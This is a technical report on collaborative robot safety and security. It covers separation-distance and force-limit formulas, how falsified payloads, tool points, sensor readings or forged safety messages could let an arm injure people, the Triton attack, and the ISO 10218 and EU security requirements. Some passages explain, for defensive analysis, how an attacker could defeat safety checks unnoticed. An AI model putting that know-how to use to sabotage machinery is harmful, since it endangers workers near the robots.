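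In a robot cell protected by a scanner, the stored size of the scanner's protective field has to match the robot's stored maximum speed. An intruder can make the field too small by shrinking it, or by raising the robot's maximum speed without touching the scanner.

The alternative is to compute the permitted speed continuously from the measured distance. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, rearrange the separation rule in this way:

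v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

Here a is the robot's deceleration, S is the measured distance and C is the combined sensing allowance. With the example's values, including a C of 0.12 metres, the arm may move at up to 0.30 metres per second when a person is 0.35 metres away, and at up to about 1.09 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away. If a sensor reports 1 metre when the person is at 0.35, the permitted speed more than triples. Calculating the limit live wastes less time than using a fixed field, but it gives a false measurement more effect on the robot.

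Companies have a financial reason to keep these distances short. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where operators stood over several shifts and used the data to propose new fields. In one cell the safety distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. Their camera had no connection to the robot's safety controls, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal, so a camera error could worsen the proposals but not directly make the cell dangerous. The participating companies required that separation before allowing the installation.

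The same trade-off affects false alarms. A large field lets the robot move fast but stops it whenever somebody walks past.

### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but is meant to keep the contact below the level of pain. A speed limit before contact limits how hard the robot can first hit someone. When sensors detect a collision, the robot stops or backs away, which limits how long and how hard it presses.

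The speed limit is necessary because collision detection comes too late to soften a fast first blow, as the DLR tests showed. In ISO's simplified collision model, when a robot with an effective mass of 11 kilograms hits a person's chest, the force peaks about 29 milliseconds after first contact. When it hits the forehead, which is stiffer, the force peaks after about 7 milliseconds. Both times are well under the 80 milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues allowed for the UR5's controller to react.

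#### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO models the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) gives the full derivation.

When the spring is most compressed, the robot and the body part move at the same speed. Since momentum does not change, that shared speed is

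v* = m_R × v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then has gone into the tissue:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v²

where

μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is the effective mass of the collision, which physicists call the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses, because part of the robot's energy goes into pushing the body part away. A spring under a force F stores the energy F² / 2k. At the highest permitted speed, the energy going into the tissue equals the energy stored at the highest permitted force:

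½ μ v_max² = F_max² / 2k

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The force limits come from measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. ISO allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second. For the chest, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi give a slow-contact limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 newtons for a short blow. They also give the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested two robot arms with and without padding and applied the same limits, 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 afterwards.

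#### What a false payload does

ISO estimates the robot's mass in a collision as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload. Take an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a stored payload of 1 kilogram. The estimate is 11 kilograms, and against a 40-kilogram chest the effective mass μ is about 8.6 kilograms. With the stiffness converted to 25,000 newtons per metre, the formula permits

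v_max = 280 / √(8.63 × 25,000) ≈ 0.60 m/s

If the gripper actually holds 8 kilograms, the robot's mass is 18 kilograms and μ is about 12.4. At 0.60 metres per second, the arm then strikes the chest with about 336 newtons, 20% over the limit. The correct speed would have been about 0.50 metres per second.

That increase is modest by itself. The limit marks the onset of pain, and 336 newtons is well below the 740 newtons that the lightest arm produced on a trapped chest in the DLR simulations. A false payload's effect on contact detection may be more serious.

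Some robot arms detect contact through the torque in their joints. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a study that set a KUKA arm to a torque limit of 25 newton-metres. Force is torque divided by the distance from the joint, so at a reach of 0.8 metres the limit corresponded to 31.25 newtons. The researchers placed the arm so that it was at full reach when nearest the participant. At a reach of 0.2 metres, the same stored limit would correspond to 125 newtons.

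A controller of this kind has to subtract the torque that the payload causes. Suppose the real load is 2 kilograms heavier than the stored value, and the arm is lowering it onto a hand that lies on a table. The controller registers an upward push only after the hand has cancelled the unexpected weight of about 20 newtons. In a simple controller with the KUKA settings, contact detection would then respond at about 51 newtons instead of 31. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would do better with a small change like this than with a much larger one. An undeclared 7 kilograms at full reach adds about 55 newton-metres, more than twice the limit, so the arm would probably stop as soon as it lifted the part.

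#### Other assumptions behind the speed limit

The formula also depends on which body part the robot can hit. The face has a slow-contact limit of 65 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 4.4 kilograms. The arm in the example, with its payload stored correctly and its speed set for contact with the chest, would hit a face with about 293 newtons. During the risk assessment, the integrator decides that the arm will not hit anyone's face. If someone later raises the arm's path by half a metre, that decision becomes wrong even though the speed and force settings have not changed.

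Trapping makes a similar difference. In the model, a trapped chest has infinite mass, so μ becomes the robot's whole mass. The correctly configured arm would then reach about 316 newtons, and the arm with the false payload about 404. A later article, *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), notes that ISO lowers the force limits for sustained contact but does not change the energy balance for a person who cannot move back. It recommends using the infinite mass wherever trapping is possible. This seems right for a security analysis too, because an attacker who can alter the arm's path may be able to choose a place where a wall or table prevents escape.

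Low speed does not guarantee safety either. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) point out that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at the standard's reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second. For an arm with 235 kilograms of moving parts and no payload, the model gives a force of about 430 newtons on a trapped chest at that speed.

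ISO limits pressure as well as force, so the shape of the contact also matters. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which sharp or edged objects damaged skin even within ISO's limits when the body part could not move. When it could move, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. Padding softens the contact, and the soft-skin study found that including its softness in the formula generally gave better predictions of the permissible speed. An integrator who raises the speed on that basis relies on the padding staying in place.

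The model is approximate even when every input is correct. It assumes a straight, head-on impact at one point and treats flesh as a perfect spring. The robot's effective mass in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of impact, and Zanella and colleagues warn that in some postures it is higher than ISO's estimate, which makes the calculated speed too high. Integrators therefore also measure the forces with instruments that imitate the body's softness. However, *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, a review of such instruments, found that laboratories with different equipment got sharply different results from identical impacts.

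### Inputs that several functions share

The stored payload affects almost every function above, including hand guiding, contact detection, the speed limit for contact and the stopping distance. In the separation example, suppose the brakes can supply only enough force to stop an 11-kilogram mass in 0.15 seconds. Stopping 18 kilograms would then take about 0.25 seconds, which increases the required distance from 0.35 to about 0.44 metres. If an integrator combines separation monitoring with force limiting so that one covers for the other, a wrong payload value may therefore cause both to fail together.

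The tool centre point is another shared value. It marks the working tip of the tool, and the robot uses it to calculate how fast the tip is moving. Suppose the arm turns about one joint and the stored point is 0.5 metres from that joint, but a longer tool puts the real tip 0.7 metres away. When the safety controller calculates a speed of 0.25 metres per second, the tip is actually moving at 0.35 metres per second.

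To hurt someone with false sensor data, an attacker usually has to send it while a person is near the robot. A false stored value stays in place until somebody notices it, so the attacker does not need to know when anyone will be in the cell. This makes stored values especially attractive to an attacker with remote access. ISO lists the settings of safety functions among the things an integrator must verify. Some newer software checks every movement against the predicted positions of people before the arm carries it out, but it also needs correct measurements of the person and a correct model of the robot.

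The table lists the main trusted inputs and what can happen when each is false. The forces and distances come from the worked examples.

| Function | Trusted input | Possible physical result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Signal from the scanner or light curtain | The arm keeps moving towards a person, or stops when nobody is there |
| Protective stop | Muting signal | A person walks through an inactive light curtain |
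| Protective stop | Stopping distance and payload | The arm stops too late |
| Emergency stop | Signal from the button | The arm keeps moving after someone presses the button |
| Emergency stop | List of machines the button stops | The arm stops but a neighbouring machine keeps running |
| Monitored standstill | Joint position sensors | The arm moves while the safety controller registers it as still |
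| Monitored standstill | "Area clear" signal or reset | The arm restarts with a person in reach |
| Enabling device | Switch position | The arm can move when nobody is holding the switch |
| Enabling device | Manual mode and its speed limit | The arm travels too far before the technician lets go |
| Hand-guided control | Force or torque sensor | The arm moves without a push, or against one |
| Hand-guided control | Weight of tool and workpiece | The arm drops or rises by itself |
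| Separation monitoring | Person's position | The arm moves at high speed beside a person |
| Separation monitoring | Robot's speed | The arm needs 0.91 m to stop safely but has 0.35 m |
| Separation monitoring | Reaction time | Each unnoticed 0.1 s uses up another 11 cm |
| Separation monitoring | Field boundaries | The arm starts to brake when the person is already too close |
| Force limiting | Payload | A blow to the chest reaches 336 N instead of 280 N, and detection of trapping comes later |
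| Force limiting | Body part within reach | A speed set for the chest produces 293 N on the face |
| Force limiting | Person's freedom to move back | A trapped chest receives 316 N instead of 280 N |
| Force limiting | Contact sensors and their thresholds | The arm keeps pressing on a trapped person |
| Force limiting | Shape of the tool or workpiece | An edge cuts the skin at a permitted force |
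| Force limiting | Tool centre point | The tip moves faster than the calculated speed and hits harder |

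## Why protection against faults does not stop an attacker

Manufacturers already protect many of the inputs that safety functions depend on. They duplicate sensors and processors, test them constantly and add checksums to messages and stored settings. These measures work very well against worn relays, electrical noise and broken cables, but much less well against a person who has studied the protections.

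### How engineers calculate reliability

Performance levels come from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls. The standard grades a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it could no longer protect anyone. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, gives the bands in the table. The last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

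| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Level d is a common requirement for robots. If 1,000 cells each ran a function at this level day and night, the function would fail dangerously about one to nine times a year across all the cells. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

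Designers usually reach level d with two channels, each of which can carry out the safety function alone, so no single component has to be that reliable. For example, two processors may both calculate the arm's speed, and either can cut the motors' power. If one freezes, the other still stops the arm. Engineers call this single-fault tolerance because no single fault in the safety-related parts disables the safety function. A second fault may still disable it if nobody has found the first.

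Diagnostics check for that first fault, for instance by comparing the two channels. Their diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that they detect. Under the standard, 60% to 90% is low and 99% or more is high. Some faults show up only when a part operates, such as a relay contact that has welded shut. Engineers therefore also run proof tests, in which they operate the equipment to uncover such faults. Hauke and colleagues report a minimum of one test a year for relays in a two-channel system at level d, and one a month at level e.

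Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, and any fault is found in a yearly test and repaired. Each channel then has about a 1 in 30 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is about 1 in 900.

### Two channels and one attacker

The multiplication behind that figure is a special case of a more general rule:

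P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

For independent faults, the second factor is still 1 in 30. But suppose both processors read their speed limit from the same file. An intruder who changes that file changes both channels, so the second factor is 1 and the second processor adds no protection. Identical firmware has almost the same effect, because a flaw that lets an attacker into one processor will probably let them into the other.

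Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when channels fail together, for example because a cabinet overheats. They estimate what share of dangerous failures happens this way, and the standard's simplified method assumes 2%. Hauke and colleagues write that at 10% or more, having two channels provides almost no benefit. For an attack through a file that both channels use, the share is 100%.

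To justify the 2%, designers must show that their system scores at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist. The checklist gives 25 points for protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference, 20 for using different technologies or designs in the two channels, and 15 for physically separating their signal paths, but none for protection against intrusion. Different designs and separation are the two items most likely to hinder an attacker, yet a system could score nothing for either and still get exactly 65 points from the other six items. A passing score is therefore poor evidence that one attack cannot defeat both channels.

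The method also lets designers ignore simultaneous faults with different causes, because they are extremely unlikely. That is reasonable for a worn relay and a cracked sensor cable, but an intruder can choose to shrink a scanner's protective field and raise the robot's speed at the same time because the combination is dangerous.

### Why an attack has no stable failure rate

The calculations assume that components fail at a constant rate for up to 20 years. They also use averages, on the reasoning that heavy use in one plant offsets light use in another. But an attacker can deliberately choose the plant with the weakest passwords, or use the same firmware flaw against every plant that has it. Random failures in 1,000 cells are spread over the year, whereas an attack on shared firmware could affect all of them on the same day.

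Software errors are a problem for similar reasons. Hauke and colleagues cite an estimate of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of ordinary code, and two or three in well-written code. Many do nothing until an unusual combination of inputs occurs. That may never happen in normal operation, but an attacker can search for the combination and produce it deliberately. The standard requires careful specification, review and testing of software rather than giving its errors a failure rate, and these measures also remove some of the flaws an attacker could use.

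Diagnostics and proof tests can miss an attack too, because they mostly look for broken hardware, and a processor that enforces the wrong speed limit may be in perfect working order. An intruder can also make a change the day after the yearly proof test and reverse it before the next one.

A performance level therefore cannot be used as the probability that a function survives an attack. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the current edition of the standard does not cover IT security but does mention that IT security can affect safety functions.

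### Checksums and authentication codes

A checksum is a number that a sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs.

A very simple checksum is the remainder after dividing a number by 97. A controller sending a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second adds the remainder, 56, so the message is "250, 56". If electrical noise turns 250 into 260, the receiver calculates 66, which does not match 56, and stops the robot. An attacker who wants a limit of 1,000 divides that number by 97, gets a remainder of 30 and sends "1000, 30", which the receiver accepts because the remainder matches.

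Industrial networks use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is also a kind of remainder but much better at catching errors. A 32-bit CRC has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so it misses roughly one random corruption in 4.3 billion. If a device sent 200 messages a second and noise scrambled every one of them, a false message would get through about once every 250 days. In practice the robot would stop long before then. But a longer CRC does not help against an attacker who can alter the message, because the calculation is public and a computer can redo it for the altered message in a tiny fraction of a second.

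NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines a message authentication code as a cryptographic checksum that uses a shared secret key to detect both accidental and intentional changes. An attacker without the key can still alter the speed limit but has to guess the matching code.

The chance of guessing correctly is small even for short codes. Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, analysed a radio link for factory sensors whose specification then had no security measures. They examined a proposal to add a 32-bit authentication code, with the receiver refusing further messages after three wrong attempts. The attacker's chance of success is then about

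3 / 2³² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than one in a billion. A 16-bit code would give about 1 in 22,000, which missed their target of 1 in 100,000. A 32-bit authentication code thus takes up no more space in a message than a 32-bit CRC, and gives similar odds against deliberate changes as the CRC gives against noise.

The key has to stay secret, and Doebbert and colleagues list a leaked key as an attack that can affect safety. An attacker can also record a genuine "area clear" message and resend it later with its valid code, so the code has to cover a counter or time stamp as well. The code does not help if the attacker controls the scanner, because the scanner would then attach a valid code to a false reading.

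### Safety messages on ordinary networks

Older safety systems often had their own wiring, but many newer ones send safety messages over the same network as other traffic, using protocols such as PROFIsafe, CIP Safety and Safety over EtherCAT. All three treat the network as a "black channel", meaning that the devices at each end check every message and do not rely on the cables and switches in between. EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Specification* excludes the transport medium from safety considerations.

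This treats the network as untrustworthy, but only with respect to faults. Hauke and colleagues list the faults that designers have to consider, including lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted and wrongly inserted messages. Designers must keep the rate of dangerous errors that escape the checks to at most 1% of the failure rate allowed for the safety function. For a function at level d, that is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one error in about 11,400 years.

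The table lists the four measures that PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes, with the fault each mainly catches. The last column assumes an attacker who can read and replace messages.

| Measure | Fault | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive number | A message goes missing or arrives twice | Continue the numbering |
| Time limit | A message arrives late | Send the false message on time |
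| Codename for sender and receiver | A message reaches the wrong device | Work out the codename and use it |
| CRC | Noise changes the data | Calculate a new CRC |

*On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control* (Åkerberg, 2009) demonstrated an attack that took control of safety-critical devices on a PROFIsafe network without any of the protocol's safety measures detecting the false data. The attacker needed access to the plant's control network, but Åkerberg found that process plants had nothing to protect safety messages from sabotage once somebody had got past outer defences such as firewalls. PROFINET, the network that commonly carries PROFIsafe, has since gained optional cryptographic protection, but older devices may not support it.

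CIP Safety uses time stamps, identifiers and CRCs. According to *CIP Safety*, published by ODVA, the trade association that manages the protocol, only safety controllers and safety devices contain it, and this "prevents standard devices from posing as safety devices". That argument holds for an ordinary sensor connected to the wrong socket, but not for an attacker's laptop, because the attacker can install software that follows the protocol.

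ODVA's *CIP Security At a Glance* (2023) lists threats to devices that use the underlying protocol, including an attacker who hijacks a connection, replays old messages or impersonates a server. ODVA addresses these threats with a separate layer called CIP Security. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) describes how this layer uses certificates to identify devices, keyed codes to detect changes to messages and encryption to hide their contents.

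Hajarnavis, Peng and colleagues (2022) modelled the combination in *Realizing Greater System Robustness Through Combining CIP Safety and CIP Security* and concluded that adding this layer strengthens the safety argument, partly because a keyed code also catches accidental errors. Some engineers had worried that the layer would undermine the safety calculation. All four authors worked for Rockwell Automation, which sells such equipment, but the reasoning is sound. They found that the most critical part is the interface inside the device where the security layer passes data to the safety layer. An attacker who controls the software there can change a message after it has passed the security layer's checks, so the safety layer still needs its own.

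CIP Safety and Safety over EtherCAT messages have a different structure, so Åkerberg's experiment does not prove that the same attack works on them. But their basic safety checks do not use a secret key either, so relying on those checks alone to stop an attacker would be unwise.

### Checksums on stored settings

The same weakness affects a robot's safety configuration. Many robots display a checksum of their stored limits, and integrators often write it on a label so that a maintainer can compare the two and notice if somebody has changed a limit by mistake. In 2017, however, IOActive changed the safety configuration of a Universal Robots arm in the maker's simulator and made the new file match the expected checksum.

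A longer checksum would make a match harder to produce, but an intruder who controls the robot's software might display the old number. A digital signature is better. The integrator signs the configuration with a private key that never goes onto the robot, and the safety controller checks the signature before it accepts new limits. Someone who breaks into the motion controller then cannot create a valid configuration. The integrator's laptop becomes a more attractive target, though, because it can be used to create one.

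### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, shut a process down when, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. They did not control robots, but they used the same approach to faults. Three processors carry out each calculation and vote on the result, so the system keeps working correctly if one fails.

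The security firm FireEye investigated and published its findings that December, calling the malicious software Triton. The attackers had taken over a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller has a key switch meant to prevent reprogramming during normal operation, but someone had left it in the programming position. The attackers added their own code to the controllers' memory, which would have let them alter the safety functions remotely.

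The attackers do not appear to have got any further. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely. According to FireEye, they did so because the program code in their redundant processors did not match. FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. US prosecutors, who in 2022 made public their charges against an employee of a Russian defence research institute, said there had been two emergency shutdowns. There was no explosion and no reported injury.

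The Triton attack shows that some attackers will target a safety system. It is weaker evidence that ordinary criminals would, since it took specialist knowledge of one controller and probably the support of a state. The controller's three redundant processors did not keep the attackers out, because all three accepted code from the same engineering computer. The comparison between the processors then exposed the attack, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. A valid change made identically to all three might have gone undetected.

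### Which protections still work

Many safeguards, however, depend on separate software or on none. A safeguard against faults also resists an attacker if defeating it requires a separate break-in or physical access to the machine.

Stopping when a signal disappears is one of the most useful fault protections. Doebbert and colleagues judged that jamming, flooding or replaying messages on their proposed radio link would not affect safety, because the equipment goes into a safe state when valid messages stop arriving. An attacker who does this can halt production but cannot keep the arm moving. Stopping works for the arm in the welding cell, but perhaps not for a standing humanoid, which could fall.

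Hardwired circuits also resist remote attacks well. If an emergency stop button physically opens the circuit that keeps the motors powered, a remote attacker has no message to forge and cannot change the wiring. On many robots, however, the button is wired to a safety controller, and the controller's software determines how the robot responds. An attacker who has changed that software may be able to disable the button, so plant staff have to trace the whole path from the button to the motor's power supply.

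Using different technologies in the two channels was worth only 20 points on the checklist, but it matters far more against an attacker. Hauke and colleagues describe systems in which one channel is programmable and the other uses a different technology, such as hydraulics. Malicious code in the programmable channel cannot spread to a valve that has no processor. Two programmable channels from different manufacturers also help, because an attacker would probably have to find two separate flaws. Much of this benefit disappears if the same maintenance laptop can change both channels.

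Comparing channels is still useful when each has its own source of information. If one processor takes the arm's speed from the motor controller and the other has its own sensor on the joint, a false speed from the motor controller produces a mismatch. If both use the motor controller's figure, the comparison will not detect the error. Physical tests are useful for the same reason. A technician who measures the real stopping distance with a separate instrument can find a changed limit that the robot's screen does not show, but only if the change is in place during the test.

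Mechanical limits are the hardest safeguards to attack remotely. Gleirscher and colleagues distinguish safety measures that need control equipment from those that do not, such as fences, lightweight components and flexible surfaces. A strong enough steel stop keeps a joint from turning towards the operator whatever the software commands, and a small motor cannot deliver more force than its design allows. But a steel stop cannot move aside when the robot needs that space for another task, and a light arm can still injure someone if it is holding a knife. Companies remove fences because they want robots to adapt to people and to changing work, and a purely mechanical safeguard cannot adapt.

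## What safety standards and laws require of security

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had no cybersecurity requirements, so a manufacturer could fully comply without considering whether someone might change a robot's speed limit over the network. The 2025 edition has such requirements, and the EU has passed laws that make some of them, and several others, legally binding. Only a small part of those laws applied on 6 December 2026.

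### The security clauses of ISO 10218

Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators. In the foreword to Part 1, ISO (2025) lists new requirements for cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The foreword to Part 2 has a shorter version of this phrase. Each part has one clause on protective measures and another on the security information required in the instruction handbook. Several neighbouring clauses also matter for security because they cover safety settings and messages.

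| Subject | Part 1 (manufacturer) | Part 2 (integrator) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity measures | 5.1.16 | 5.2.16 |
| Cybersecurity in the handbook | 7.5.11 | 7.5.23 |
| Parameterization of safety functions | 5.3.5 | 5.5.5 |
| Communications | 5.3.6 | 5.5.9 |
| Tool centre point setting | 5.1.14 | 5.2.14 |
| Payload setting | 5.1.15 | 5.2.15 |

The numbering is easy to confuse, because clause 7.5.11 of Part 2 covers remote interventions and not cybersecurity in general.

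The manufacturer must carry out a cyber threat assessment. If it shows that a threat could create a security risk, the manufacturer must secure the robot's communication interfaces, authenticate its users and encrypt its protocols, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The handbook must then describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and the organisational measures the user still needs to take.

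The integrator must also carry out a threat assessment, and must prevent unauthorised access to the controls of the whole application. The integrator's handbook must cover measures such as firewalls and recovery plans, as well as updates the user will have to install.

Both assessments are necessary because the manufacturer and the integrator know different things. In the welding cell described earlier, the robot's manufacturer can examine the teach pendant, the network port and how the controller stores its safety configuration, but it cannot know that the buyer will connect the cell to an accounting system or that a maintenance contractor will have remote access. The integrator should know both, but has to rely on the manufacturer's handbook for how the robot handles passwords and updates.

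Users have a much smaller role than manufacturers and integrators. ISO (2025) names manufacturers, integrators and safety bodies as the main audience for Part 2, and lists users among the others it may affect. A user who integrates the equipment takes on the integrator's duties, but other users mostly receive information. If a user never installs the updates the handbook calls for, the cell can become insecure even though the manufacturer and integrator both followed the standard.

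#### How much protection is enough

The protective measures depend on the assessment, so a careless assessment can leave out most of them. An integrator who writes that the robot cell has no outside connection may conclude that it needs no further protection, but that conclusion will be wrong once somebody plugs in a modem.

Part 2 gives integrators little help with this. It makes 39 other standards binding in whole or in part, on subjects from lighting to hot surfaces, but none is a security standard. Part 1 is one of the 39 and has security clauses, but they cover the robot.

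The drafts of Part 1 were more specific. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes the final drafts that experts submitted for evaluation in 2022. The draft of Part 1 referred manufacturers to IEC 62443, the main series of industrial security standards, and generally treated security level 2 as adequate for anything that could start or stop the robot or change its safety settings, and level 1 as adequate for other parts of the controller. Level 2 is meant to protect against deliberate attackers with simple means, so it would not cover a specialist team like the one behind Triton.

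#### Settings and messages

The clauses on parameterization cover how people enter safety settings and confirm that the robot has stored the right ones. Hartmann and colleagues mention checksums and identifiers for this purpose, and report that Part 2 also requires protection against unauthorised changes. A checksum can help confirm the stored settings, but IOActive's test on a simulated arm showed that it can't protect them from unauthorised changes by itself, so an integrator also needs access control, a digital signature or something equivalent.

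For communications, the standard uses network categories from IEC 62280, which originated in railway signalling. A category 1 network is closed, and the designer knows every device on it. A category 2 network may change over time, but the designer can still rule out unauthorised access. If the designer cannot rule it out, the network belongs in category 3 and its safety messages need cryptographic protection.

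Choosing the category is therefore a security decision, even though it appears in a clause on functional safety. Suppose an integrator puts the welding cell's network in category 2, and a year later a contractor adds a remote maintenance link. The category is now out of date, and an attacker on the link may be able to forge a scanner's "area clear" message if only a CRC protects it. The new edition calls a false message that appears genuine a "masked message" and requires countermeasures.

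#### Remote and wireless control

Part 2 also sets conditions for activating remote control and gives local control priority. KAN explains that only one control station, local or remote, may be active at a time. This should keep a supplier in another city from moving the arm while a technician is using the teach pendant. The rule protects against an intruder only if the software that assigns control is secure.

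Wireless pendants must pair with one identified robot and detect a lost signal. In the drafts, a tablet or phone that can start a movement needs an emergency stop and an enabling button, while one that only displays information does not. The exemption is sensible as long as the robot rejects commands from that device. If the tablet only hides the "start" button, an attacker could send the start command without using the screen.

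### What falls outside the safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that an installation is safe enough. Under ISO 10218, this argument rests on a risk assessment that follows ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. ISO 12100 defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". This definition, together with the words "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", excludes many attacks that a company would consider serious.

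An intruder who copies the welding programs and sells them to a competitor puts nobody in physical danger, so the theft can stay outside the safety case. An attack that drives the gripper into the welding machine while the cell is empty can stay outside for the same reason. An attack that halts production also falls outside, because a stationary arm is normally safe. Sabotage that weakens the welds may fall outside too, since it eventually injures a driver rather than someone near the robot.

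An intruder who steals a password or the safety configuration may be preparing to change a safety limit, so an assessor should not assume that data theft is harmless. A collision can also throw fragments at a person outside the cell. The assessor has to consider the possible physical consequences of each attack before excluding it.

Limiting the clauses in this way is reasonable for a safety standard, because experts on contact forces and brakes are not the right people to decide how a company should protect its trade secrets. But a buyer may wrongly take "complies with ISO 10218:2025" to mean that the robot is secure. Buyers who want to protect their machines, designs and output need a second analysis and have to write its results into the contract.

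### Robot classes and collaborative applications

In the 2025 edition, a Class I robot has an arm that weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II. Safety functions generally have to reach performance level d in Class II but only level b in Class I, so those in Class I may fail dangerously 3 to 100 times as often.

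Manufacturers must determine the class from what the arm can physically do, ignoring any limits imposed by safety functions. They cannot put a fast arm in Class I by limiting its speed to 250 millimetres per second in software. This helps security because an attacker who disables every safety function on a Class I arm still controls only a slow, weak arm. The UR5 in the Montreal tests moved at nearly twelve times the Class I speed, so it would be in Class II, as would most arms that people call cobots.

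Safety functions at level b usually have less redundancy, so an attacker may find them easier to defeat. The standard allows this lower level on the assumption that the arm itself is fairly harmless, but even a weak arm can point a laser at somebody's eyes.

The separation formula from ISO/TS 15066 is binding, while the force and pressure limits from the same document are in an informative annex. The main text still refers to those limits, and integrators must measure contact forces in applications that rely on them. Integrators must also specifically assess contact with the head and face. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become its own standard eventually.

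The integrator's handbook must now list the effective masses, contact areas and force limits for power and force limiting, and the stopping distances for separation monitoring. A maintainer can compare these figures with the values in the robot to find any that have been changed. An intruder could also learn from the same pages which values to change, so the user should restrict who can read them.

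Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, compared with just a few in 2011, and each may add stored limits, inputs and messages that need protecting. Hartmann and colleagues expect engineering costs to rise even for simple applications. A small integrator with nobody who understands networks as well as machinery will have to hire someone who does.

### Supporting standards

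Four other documents deal with the connection between safety and security. None is specific to robots.

ISO/TR 22100-4, a technical report from 2018, explains to machine manufacturers how computer attacks can affect safety. Its guidance is not binding. It covers machines when they first go on sale or into service, and excludes people who defeat safeguards by physical manipulation. A manufacturer who followed only this report could therefore overlook the risk that an employee with a key to the control cabinet bypasses a safeguard.

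IEC TS 63074 deals more directly with safety functions. IEC, the international body for electrical standards, first published it as a technical report in 2019 and replaced that with a technical specification in 2023. It takes the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety-related control systems and applies them to machines. The engineer has to consider direct attacks on the safety controller and indirect ones through another part of the machine. In the welding cell, an indirect attack might begin on a camera that shares a network with the safety controller.

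IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, describes how safety and security engineers divide their work. It introduces a security perimeter, a physical or logical border around equipment that security measures protect. Security engineers defend the border and keep those measures effective, while safety engineers analyse faults inside it. The two teams exchange information so that neither team's measures undermine the other's.

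This means safety engineers do not have to calculate a failure rate for attackers, which they cannot do meaningfully, as the previous section explained. It also makes the safety analysis depend on the perimeter keeping attackers out. In the Triton attack, the attackers would have been inside a perimeter that enclosed both the engineering computer and the safety controllers. Safety engineers who use the report therefore need to know what the analysis assumes about every computer within the perimeter.

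EN 50742 is meant to support the new EU machinery law's requirements on protection against corruption. Corruption here means an accidental or deliberate change to software, data or signals. The European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC circulated a draft in 2025 that let manufacturers choose between a method written for machinery and one based on IEC 62443. In January 2026, the machine tool association CECIMO wrote in its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* that the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026, leaving manufacturers only weeks to apply them before the law took effect.

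ISO is also preparing guidance on Part 2 of the robot standard. ISO lists it as ISO/CD TR 20218-3, a committee draft.

### European Union law

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, however, a machine built to a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

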